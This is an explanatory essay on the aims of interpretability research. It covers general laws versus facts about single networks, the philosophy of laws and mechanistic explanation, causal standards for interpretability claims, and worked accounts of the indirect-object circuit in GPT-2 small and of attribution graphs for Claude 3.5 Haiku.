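# What interpretability research should aim for: general laws of model behaviour or facts about specific weights

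## Two things interpretability can aim for

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program that computes with a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training sets. Training doesn't produce an explanation of how the finished program works, even for the people who built it, and interpretability researchers try to supply one.

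Some interpretability researchers want to describe a single trained network correctly, down to which parts do what. Others want statements that hold for many networks, including ones nobody has examined or built yet. The two aims require different evidence, and a result that serves one can be nearly useless for the other.

### What a neural network consists of

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. For a single unit, or neuron, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, a common form of the computation is

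a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The values w₁ to wₙ and b are weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed for every input. The result a is an activation, which changes with the input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah likens weights to the instructions of a compiled program and activations to the contents of its memory while it runs. On this view, we can't interpret a weight of 0.8 between two neurons until we know what the activations at either end stand for.

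A language model is a network trained on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts with random weights. Each training step runs the network on some text, computes an error, called the loss, that is large when the network gave the actual next token a low probability, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times with more text.

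Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads that move information from some positions in the text to others. For each token, a typical head divides a total attention of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and passes on information from each position in proportion to its share. A head that gives nine tenths of its attention to the token immediately before mainly moves information about that token one position later. Researchers call this a previous-token head.

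A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image-recognising networks, describes neurons in a network called InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges at one orientation, and another neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Features and neurons do not always match up. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious property in common. The essay therefore defines a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of the activations in a layer, which may or may not coincide with a single neuron. The definition is still unsettled. Olah notes that requiring a feature to be a property people can put into words would exclude any feature humans don't understand, while counting any function of the input would include arbitrary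 mixtures such as "car or cat".

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. InceptionV1 has a circuit for cars, in which a neuron in the middle layers uses earlier features to respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues consider such a description falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

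Training also involves chance. A recipe fixes the network's design, the data and the procedure, but a random number generator sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. The generator starts from a number called the random seed, and running the same recipe with two seeds produces two networks with different weights throughout. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Researchers can study the effect of chance directly in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the family, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five sizes, or fifty instances of five recipes.

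### One claim read both ways

The Pythia model with 14 million weights has six layers with four heads each. Suppose a researcher examines one instance of it and reports that its head 3 of layer 4 attends to the preceding word. A colleague makes the broader claim that every transformer trained on text forms such a head.

To check the first claim, the researcher runs varied text through the network and averages the share of attention that head 3 gives to the preceding token ("word" is a simplification). A high average on stories, program code and several languages would confirm the claim. If the head attended elsewhere on much ordinary text, the claim would be false, or true only for some kinds of text. Evidence from other networks is irrelevant to this claim. Showing that the network uses the head requires more evidence. Trott calls the right attention pattern necessary but not sufficient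 for establishing a head's function. The usual further test is ablation, in which the researcher removes or neutralises the head and sees which predictions get worse.

The colleague's claim is harder to test. If it is read strictly, one text-trained transformer without a previous-token head would refute it, and no number of successes can prove it, since most of the networks it covers do not exist yet. In practice, researchers examine a sample and generalise to a population. Trott points out that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. The available models exist because they suited some research project or company, so even a survey of all of them could mislead. The claim becomes testable once its scope is specified, for instance as transformers with at least two layers, within a given range of sizes, trained on natural-language text.

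The word "such" also needs defining. In the address "head 3 of layer 4", the head number is arbitrary, because a layer adds up the contributions of its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping heads 1 and 3 together with all their weights leaves the network's computation unchanged. Four heads can be ordered in 24 ways, so a six-layer network with four heads per layer has 24⁶, or about 191 million, equivalent versions that differ only in how their heads are numbered. Trott argues in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a finding about particular head numbers therefore gives no reason to expect the same numbers after retraining with another seed. Layer numbers are not arbitrary, because layers run in a fixed order. A general claim could therefore concern what the head does, how deep in the network it sits, or when in training it appears. Trott's experiment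 on Pythia seeds compares the last two.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. Every transformer might have a previous-token head, but this network's might be in layer 2, not layer 4. Or head 3 of layer 4 might behave exactly as reported, but only because of the random seed used in training, and other transformers might have no such head.

### Idiographic and nomothetic

These two aims match a distinction the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband drew in *Geschichte und Naturwissenschaft* ("History and Natural Science"), his 1894 rectorial address at the University of Strasbourg. He called a science nomothetic if it seeks general laws and treats each case as an example of its type, and idiographic if it tries to describe what is particular to one object, as a historian does with a single revolution.

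Windelband was arguing against his contemporary Wilhelm Dilthey, who had separated the human sciences from the natural sciences by the kind of experience each rests on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband* explains, Windelband wanted a division by goals of knowledge, not by subject matter. One and the same object can be studied either way, and most sciences do some of both. Idiographic work in particular leans on general causal knowledge borrowed from elsewhere. (Windelband did not always keep to this himself, and often wrote "natural" for nomothetic and "historical" for idiographic.)

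All of this applies to neural networks. A researcher can study GPT-2, a much-studied language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as an example of transformers in general or for its own sake, and the measurements may be identical. Studying a specific network also depends on general knowledge, since a researcher who reads an attention pattern in one network relies on knowing how attention works in all transformers.

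Trott holds that interpretability is "arguably nomothetic in nature", meaning that it seeks general laws, although its practitioners study one or a few model instances at a time. If he is right, the field has a sampling problem that researchers seldom mention. Trott grants that the problem disappears if the aim is instead idiographic, to describe a particular network, because a correct map of that network is then the whole task. His evidence for the nomothetic reading is mainly that prominent programme statements, including *Zoom In*, name universal circuits as a goal. This shows that some leading researchers have that ambition, but it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, since Trott does not count how many studies claim anything beyond the model they examined.

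### What depends on universality

*Zoom In* also gives the best-known explanation of why the choice matters. Its third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. If this held in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues write, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

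"Zoom In" compares the failure of universality to a biology in which every species had its own unrelated set of organelles and proteins. Cell biology would make little sense as a general subject, and people would study the cells of a few species they cared about. According to the paper, circuits research would survive without universality, but as a different kind of research.

Universality mainly affects how much work interpretability takes. The group had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and still said it had only scratched the surface of a single vision model. If universality holds, researchers can reuse much of that work on the next model rather than starting again with each release. The group's evidence for universality, which the essay calls anecdotal, was that a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, had appeared in several image networks.

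If software could quickly map the circuits of any new network, starting again would take less work and a catalogue would have less practical value. Trott replies that researchers would then have maps of many individual networks and would still want a theory of what makes two of them alike. This seems right if the goal is understanding. But someone who only needs to check one model would have little reason to generalise if mapping were easy and reliable.

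### Three distinctions that people run together

Discussions of the two aims often mix up three separate questions. The first is whether a claim covers many networks or one. The second is whether it concerns behaviour, meaning the outputs a network gives, or internals, meaning its weights and activations. The third is whether it is coarse, about averages and large structures, or fine, about single parts and single responses. All eight combinations of answers occur, although it is easy to picture general knowledge as coarse and behavioural, like a law about average error, and particular knowledge as a fine-grained inventory of weights. The table's claims about "this network" are invented for illustration.

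| | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| General, behaviour | Average error falls smoothly as language models and their training data grow | Language models tend to continue a repeated phrase as it continued the first time |
| General, internals | In image networks built with parallel branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch | The first layer of image networks learns Gabor filters |
| Particular, behaviour | This network answers 71% of the questions in a test correctly | This network refuses a certain request in English and grants it in French |
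| Particular, internals | Removing layer 5 of this network hardly changes its average error | Head 3 of layer 4 in this network attends to the preceding token |

Gabor filters show that a general claim can be about weights. They are small grids of weights in which positive and negative stripes alternate and fade towards the edges, and each responds to an edge or stripe at one orientation. Olah and colleagues say it is widely accepted that vision models trained on natural images learn these filters in the first layer. Their essay also describes a possible example from deeper in a network. In InceptionV1, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation are positive along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. This is so far a fact about one network, but it would become a general claim about weights if researchers found matching detectors in many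 models, with the same arrangement of weights between them. The essay proposes this test for universal circuits.

The claim about refusal in English and French is a particular claim about behaviour. It covers only one model, and a user can check it without looking at the weights.

Coarse and fine descriptions can also support each other. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which describes a gas well until the gas condenses into a liquid. Predicting that exception requires a finer-grained theory. He hopes that circuits will similarly predict exceptions to coarse regularities about neural networks.

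Repetition within one network can also be mistaken for generality. A statement about every curve detector in InceptionV1 covers many parts, but it is still particular in the sense used here because it concerns one model instance. Olah calls a low-level pattern that recurs within one network a "motif" and reserves "universality" for patterns that recur across networks.

### The main positions

Researchers disagree about where the effort should go. Olah treats close study of features and circuits as a foundation for checking more general abstractions built later. Others would first establish regularities in models' behaviour before examining their internals, much as experimental psychologists do with people. Some look for the explanation of a network in its training, so they vary the data or the procedure and observe what forms. Supporters of learning mechanics hope for something like a physics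 of training, stated in aggregate quantities such as the loss. Among those who study internals, some pursue the ambitious programme of reverse-engineering networks as completely as possible. Others follow the pragmatic programme and choose questions and methods by whether they help with concrete safety problems in current models.

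## When a regularity counts as a law, and whether laws explain

Suppose every transformer with at least two layers, trained on natural-language text, forms a previous-token head. Researchers could still disagree about whether this is a law or a coincidence among the models trained so far, and about whether it explains why any one transformer has such a head. Philosophers of science have argued about laws and explanation since the 1940s, mostly with physics, psychology and biology in mind, and much of the argument also applies to neural networks.

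### Explanation as deduction from laws

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the classic account in 1948. On this covering-law account, we explain an event by deducing it from one or more laws together with the conditions that held at the start. We explain a law by deriving it from more fundamental laws, as physicists derive the law of the simple pendulum from Newton's laws of motion. For the previous-token head, the argument would run:

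1. Law: every transformer with at least two layers, trained on natural-language text, forms a previous-token head.
2. Condition: this network is a six-layer transformer trained on natural-language text.
3. Conclusion: this network has a previous-token head.

The same argument, made before anyone examined the network, would have been a prediction. Supporters of the account held that explanations and predictions have the same logical structure.

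Few philosophers defend the account today, because an argument of this form can be valid and have true premises but still explain nothing. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, so we can deduce the storm from the reading. But low air pressure causes both, and as Siegel and Craver point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, the storm would come even if someone destroyed every barometer. We can also deduce a cause from its effect. We can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. Likewise, if a formula relates a model's average error to its number of weights, we can calculate the number of weights from the error, but the error does not explain why the model has that many. The argument can also include irrelevant facts. If we add "on a Tuesday" to both premises about the transformer,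 the argument stays valid, and the day of the week becomes part of the supposed explanation.

### Laws as things to be explained

Defenders of the covering-law account looked for a criterion that would separate explanatory laws from the rest. The philosopher Robert Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, suspects there is none to find, because laws describe what happens without giving the reason. One of his examples is Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, here in ångströms:

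λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives about 6562 angstroms, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Finding lines where the formula predicts them confirms it, but nobody thinks it explains why the lines are there.

Cummins argues that the laws of psychology are all like this. In the McGurk effect, people watching a speaker's mouth hear a consonant like the one the mouth appears to form, even when the sound is different. Saying that someone misheard a consonant because of the McGurk effect only redescribes what happened. Psychologists call such laws "effects", which Cummins takes literally to mean things that need explaining. He also separates explanation from prediction. Tide tables predicted the tides for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions. Conversely, we understand how a leaf falls but cannot predict its path.

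Cummins makes an exception for fundamental physics. The laws of motion apply to everything, so they do not depend on how a particular kind of object is put together, as the laws of livers, engines and minds do. Neural networks belong with livers, engines and minds. On his view, then, the regularity about previous-token heads would need explaining, as would the scaling laws that relate a model's error to its size.

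Cummins's alternative is functional analysis, which breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities and shows how they combine. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do one simple task and the tasks follow in the right order. The analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original capacity and different in kind from it, so that their organisation accounts for more of it.

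Effects still help researchers choose between analyses. Cummins imagines two machines that multiply correctly, one by the method taught in school and the other by repeated addition. The repeated-addition machine takes about twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, while the school-method machine's time depends roughly on the number of digits in the multiplier. The timing is incidental to multiplying, but it is evidence about the method, unless one machine was built to imitate the other's delays.

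The steps of an analysis need not match the system's parts. A person multiplying 27 by 32 on paper multiplies 2 by 7 along the way, but as far as anyone knows, no part of the brain is dedicated to that step. A researcher could break a network's task into the right steps without finding a head or neuron for each. Cummins therefore requires the analysis to end in capacities that we can explain from the system itself. He notes that this is harder for trained networks, because people can train a network to do a task they don't know how to do and still have little idea how it does it.

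His argument is convincing against using a regularity to explain its own instances, but less so against using one to explain something else. The debate about mechanisms has depended on that difference.

### Mechanisms, and the case for laws without them

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the best-known account of mechanistic explanation in 2000. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organised such that they are productive of regular changes". The standard example is a neuron sending a signal. Channels in its membrane open when the voltage across the membrane passes a threshold, sodium ions flow in, the change in voltage opens the neighbouring channels, and the signal travels along the cell. The explanation describes the parts, what they do and how their organisation makes one step lead to the next. Craver and David Kaplan later added the minimum requirement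 that a model explaining how a system works must include some information about its internal mechanism, though not every detail.

James Woodward and Michael Rescorla have objected that this would rule out ordinary explanations. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas without mentioning molecules, yet scientists routinely use it to explain things. Siegel and Craver reply that mechanists can accept such explanations. If a balloon pops because someone heated it with a hairdryer, the gas law helps explain why, since heating the gas was a cause and the law describes the difference it made. If someone asks why gases expand when heated, citing the gas law only restates the question, and the answer has to refer to molecules.

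On this reply, a law can explain an event without describing a mechanism, which is what Woodward and Rescorla needed, but it does not explain why the law itself holds, which was Cummins's point. Similarly, a regularity about transformers could explain why a particular change to the training data altered a model's behaviour, even if the regularity itself remained unexplained.

Other philosophers doubt that laws and mechanisms are alternatives. In *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018) argue that most good mechanistic explanations are covering-law explanations. The account of the neuron depends on Coulomb's law, by which opposite charges attract and like charges repel. This law holds far outside neurons. We understand why the signal travels by seeing that it must, given how the parts are arranged and the laws they obey.

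Neural networks are an unusually clean test of this proposal because researchers know exactly which rules of arithmetic their parts follow, and the weights and the input supply the conditions. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore deduce every output by running the network. This deduction fits the covering-law form perfectly, but it doesn't improve our understanding of how the network works. Laws governing the parts may be necessary for an explanation, but we also need a description of the network's organisation that is simpler than the full calculation.

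### Invariance

No language model released so far has a quadrillion weights, but this is an accidental truth, because nothing about training prevents someone with enough money from building one that large. Woodward's work on causation offers a way to separate such accidents from laws. An intervention changes one factor directly and affects other things only through that change. A generalisation is invariant if it continues to hold when we intervene on the factors it relates. The gas law is invariant over a wide range of temperatures, since when we heat a gas, its pressure or volume changes as the formula predicts. The rule that a storm follows a falling barometer is not, since forcing the needle down does not bring a storm. A generalisation can be invariant within limits, so the gas law's failure for condensing gases restricts its scope without making it accidental.

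"All models tested so far do X" only describes past observations. Suppose researchers find a previous-token head in all fifty of the Pythia instances described earlier. Those models share a design and training text, so this result would mainly show that the random seed doesn't matter. It would leave open whether the design, the text or something else is responsible. Researchers would learn more by changing how they build and train the models. They could train a model on text with shuffled tokens, so that the preceding token no longer helped to predict the next. If the head stopped forming, they would have found a boundary of the law and a clue to why it holds within that boundary. They could also vary the number of layers or the training procedure. A regularity that survived all these changes would support predictions about models nobody has trained yet, which a count of similar models cannot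 do.

The right intervention depends on the claim. Researchers can test what an attention head does by ablating it in a trained transformer, but to test whether transformers form that head, they must change the training.

Invariance is also different from breadth. If head 3 of layer 4 in one network attends to the preceding token in every language and on every topic a researcher tries, that regularity is robust even though it covers only one network.

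### Exceptions and "other things being equal"

Most laws outside fundamental physics have exceptions, which scientists allow for with the phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". Critics usually object that this makes a law impossible to refute, because anyone can explain away a failure by saying that other things were not equal. Cartwright and colleagues distinguish two ways the phrase can fail. Their Empty reading is that the law holds under conditions nobody has specified, so the law has no content. Their Boring reading is that it holds under some conditions or other, which is true of almost anything.

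Cartwright and colleagues adopt the philosopher Michael Strevens's proposal that "other things being equal" refers to a particular mechanism in working order. "Other things being equal, pressing the lever flushes the toilet" then means that pressing the lever causes a flush by way of this cistern, provided that the tank is full and nothing is broken. That claim could be false, and people can use it without knowing how a cistern works, as long as they can recognise one. Cartwright and colleagues call the recognisable signs of a suitable system markers, and they call what we learn about damaging or protecting it cautions. For example, a gardener can identify an acorn by sight and know not to plant one that still floats after a day in water, without understanding how oaks grow.

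For a law about transformers, a model's published design and training data could serve as markers of whether the law applies, and further training after release might call for a caution. The markers have to be independent of the result. If researchers excluded a transformer from the law only because it had no previous-token head, they would be returning to the Boring reading.

Some regularities break when people rely on them. Economists once observed that unemployment fell in the short term when inflation rose, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. Robert Lucas argued that this relationship depended on businesses mistaking general inflation for higher demand for their own goods. Once a government raised inflation on purpose, businesses would recognise it and no longer hire more workers in response. A regularity linking some internal signal to dishonest answers might also break if developers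 trained models to suppress the signal.

### What a testable general claim has to include

Interpretability papers rarely specify their claims this carefully. In *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers state three things. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart with the available evidence.

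They illustrate the proposal with refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Let h be the activations at some layer. A researcher might find that h helps predict whether the model will refuse:

p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)

This is an association, and it shows only that information about refusal is available at that layer. To learn whether the layer influences refusal, the researcher has to set the activations to some value h′ and measure what changes:

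p(refusal | do(h := h′)) ≠ p(refusal)

A model can make little use of information that a classifier can read from its activations. Joshi and colleagues describe work on BERT, a Google language model, in which a simple classifier identified parts of speech from the activations with more than 97% accuracy. Yet when other researchers removed the information that such classifiers rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

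A successful intervention may show that one set of parts is sufficient to change the behaviour without showing that the model needs those parts. It shows that a circuit affecting the behaviour exists, but not that it is the only one, as the phrase "the circuit" implies. Joshi and colleagues place claims about what would have happened on one specific prompt at a still higher level, and say that ordinary interventions cannot support them without further assumptions. This seems too strict for activations in a network run without random sampling, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything upstream held fixed, and see whether the output differs. It is still uncertain whether the changed activation represented the concept the researcher had in mind.

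Joshi and colleagues used language models to rate 185 claims from 50 papers and estimate how often the wording goes beyond the evidence. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supported, most often because papers described intervention experiments with phrases such as "encodes" or "the circuit". This figure is uncertain, partly because seven models agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The share fell to 47% when cases that depended on conventional phrasing were excluded, and to 41.9% when the model that had produced the main ratings repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Strong wording is evidently common, but Joshi and colleagues stress that their study does not show that the underlying findings are wrong.

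Take the vague claim "Language models use previous-token heads to continue repeated phrases." A testable version might look like this, with thresholds chosen only for illustration:

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Models | The fifty Pythia instances |
| Inputs | Sequences of 50 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy |
| Quantity | The average fall in the probability of the correct next token during the copy |
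| Intervention | Replacing the output of the head that attends most to the preceding token with that head's average output on other text |
| Comparison | The same treatment of a randomly chosen other head in the same layer |
| Prediction | A larger fall than in the comparison in at least 45 of the 50 instances |
| Alternatives left open | Other heads may also contribute; the head may matter for some reason other than its attention to the preceding token |

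The rewritten claim is narrower, and six failures among the fifty instances would refute it. It does not cover natural text or models from other companies. Extending it to them raises the question of when an effect found in one setting will hold in another, which causal researchers call transportability. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a change to a model's activations that makes the model more honest on one set of prompts. Whether the same change works on other prompts or in another model depends on how the settings differ, and researchers have to argue for the extension or test it.

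### Mechanism and behaviour

The example also shows how closely claims about mechanisms depend on behaviour, since the researcher intervenes inside the model but measures the effect in its predictions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". Behaviour gives researchers something to explain and then helps them narrow down the possible mechanisms, particularly when they look at unusual inputs, the way performance breaks down, or errors that one algorithm would produce and another would not. In Cummins's example of two multiplying machines, the timing is evidence against one method before anyone opens the casing.

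Behaviour alone often can't identify a model's mechanism because, as Williams and colleagues accept, different algorithms can produce the same outputs. They also question whether a network has one correct division into parts. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, find coarser or finer features depending on the settings researchers choose. Williams and colleagues suggest that several divisions may be legitimate, just as biologists can study an animal as organs or as cells, and that the choice should depend on what researchers want to predict, control or understand. Many researchers, however, treat the variation as a defect that conceals the true features.

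This pluralism must still allow that some descriptions are wrong. Two descriptions at different levels of detail can both be correct if the finer one accounts for the coarser one. If two descriptions give different predictions for the same ablation, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the goals of the research. Joshi and colleagues' requirement to state which alternatives the evidence leaves open helps tell these cases apart.

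### Rivals, or answers to different questions

The choice between studying laws and studying mechanisms is largely separate from the choice between general and particular knowledge. A textbook account of the neuron describes a mechanism shared by billions of cells, while a regularity in how one model responds to flattery concerns a single network. Researchers who want general knowledge can therefore look for mechanisms that recur, and those who want to describe one network can look for regularities within it.

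Siegel and Craver make a more suitable distinction, between explaining something by its prior causes and explaining it by its parts. A kidney keeps the concentration of the blood stable because natural selection shaped kidneys to do so, and also because of how its filters and tubules work together now. Similarly, a network may continue repeated phrases because its training text contained many repetitions, and also because certain attention heads pass information to one another. The explanation by training will usually apply to other networks with similar training, while the explanation by parts may apply only to this one. The two explanations are compatible, and each includes information the other lacks.

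The two aims can bear on the same question. Suppose every transformer tested, across many changes of recipe, has had a previous-token head, and a researcher finds none in a new transformer within the regularity's scope. The regularity is a good reason to repeat the measurement, since an error may be more likely than an exception. If the head is still missing, that network doesn't have one, and the law as stated is false.

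## Evidence from taking apart one trained network

Researchers have to examine a particular transformer's parts to find out whether it has a previous-token head and relies on it. They usually choose a behaviour, locate the parts involved, change them to see what happens to the output, propose what each part computes, and test the proposal on new inputs.

Each step supports a different conclusion. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer five principles for keeping the conclusions apart, drawn largely from the history of neuroscience:

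- Treat the choice of unit (neuron, feature, head, circuit) as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that is present in the network from information the network uses.
- Distinguish showing that a part matters from knowing what it does.
- Distinguish knowing what the parts do from knowing how they depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same when conditions change, and reconsider the choice of unit accordingly.

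They add a warning that applies to all five, which is that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

### Choosing a behaviour and finding the parts

A much-used example of the procedure is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It examined how the model finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

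The team measured success by the difference in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). Over 100,000 sentences, it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the same model's accuracy on the task as 79.7%. Both figures can be right, because a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still give the highest probability to some other word. In the 2022 experiments, the model gave the right name an average probability of 49%. A circuit that explains why the model ranks one name above the other therefore explains only part of what the model does with the sentence.

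Wang and colleagues located the parts with a technique they call path patching. They paired each test sentence with one that had three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They then ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on the paired sentence, and let this change reach the final scores only along paths that avoided all other heads. A sharp fall in the logit difference meant that the head had been passing information about the names directly to the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Three of them, the "name movers", pushed the output towards the right name, and two others pushed it away. The team then patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers, and kept working backwards through the network in the same way.

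This kind of swap shows which information the network uses, whereas a classifier might detect "Mary" at points that make no difference to the answer, as with BERT and parts of speech. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding about human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

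Researchers who remove a head also have to choose what replaces its output. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output over the sentences with three names, calculated separately for each sentence template. This preserved the grammar of the sentence but removed the information about which name occurred twice. A different replacement might have led them to a somewhat different circuit.

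The team chose attention heads as its units of analysis and left the rest of each layer running normally. The rest is mainly an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. Knocking out any single MLP except the first did little harm, which seemed to support the choice. But when the team knocked out all the MLPs after the first at once, the model could no longer do the task, so the neurons evidently do something necessary that the circuit of heads doesn't explain.

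### From an effect to a role

An ablation can show that the output depends on a head without showing what the head does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but finches with a permanent lesion in the same region recover. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions downstream, so its immediate effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does.

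Wang and colleagues therefore tested each proposed role separately. If a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, it should copy any name. For each of 1,000 name tokens, the team took the activations and used the head's weights to calculate what the head would output if it attended only to that token. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

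The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the example sentence, their proposed roles are:

| Group | Where the heads attend | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Record that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
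| S-inhibition heads | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | From the final "to" to the names | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Varies from head to head | Take over if the name movers fail |

To show how the groups depend on one another, the team had to change one kind of information at a time. The S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the name "John", or away from the position where "John" first appeared. Both signals mattered, the position more than the name. The team then altered only the position information coming from the duplicate-token and induction heads. This produced at least 88% of the fall in logit difference seen when the team patched the S-inhibition heads themselves.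 Changing the names and keeping the positions produced less than 8% of that fall. The earlier heads therefore supply the position signal, and the S-inhibition heads pass it on.

The induction heads played an unexpected role. Researchers had previously found that these heads continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that came next the first time. In this task, their output points to an earlier position, so labelling them by their usual function would have misdescribed what they do here.

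### Testing the circuit as a whole

If the model finds the right name by rejecting the one that occurs twice, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model detects duplicates, but weaker evidence for the details of the circuit. The team admits that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads behaved on them in ways the original analysis did not cover.

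The team also tested the circuit by removing every head outside it and leaving the MLPs in place. The circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came closer, falling short by only 0.1, so good performance on this test did not prove that a circuit was complete.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike after losing the same heads. When they removed heads at random, or a whole group at once, only the full circuit still matched the model. But when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal would produce the largest gap between the full circuit and the model, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). The gap for the smaller circuit was about as large.

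The backup heads are one reason for such gaps. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads took over their work. The team suspects that this results from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but did not test the idea. A researcher who had only ablated the name movers might have concluded that they were unimportant.

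These findings all describe one model. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found only a few heads with a strong direct effect on the output, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are units defined by a model's designers. Neurons are less convenient to study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They trained another network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million features in place of neurons, with only a few features active at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper and also apply it to an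 18-layer model.

For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. They discard the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer, with "error nodes" for whatever the substitute model fails to reproduce. The method copies attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why an attention head attended where it did, which for many prompts is the main thing to explain.

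The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified "Texas" and then combined it with "capital" to reach "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested this idea in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer, because a model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to name California's capital.

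The same team found signs of planning in rhyming poems. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second, and changing them then changed the second line's last word. The team found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have planned in a way the transcoder did not capture, or may not have planned at all.

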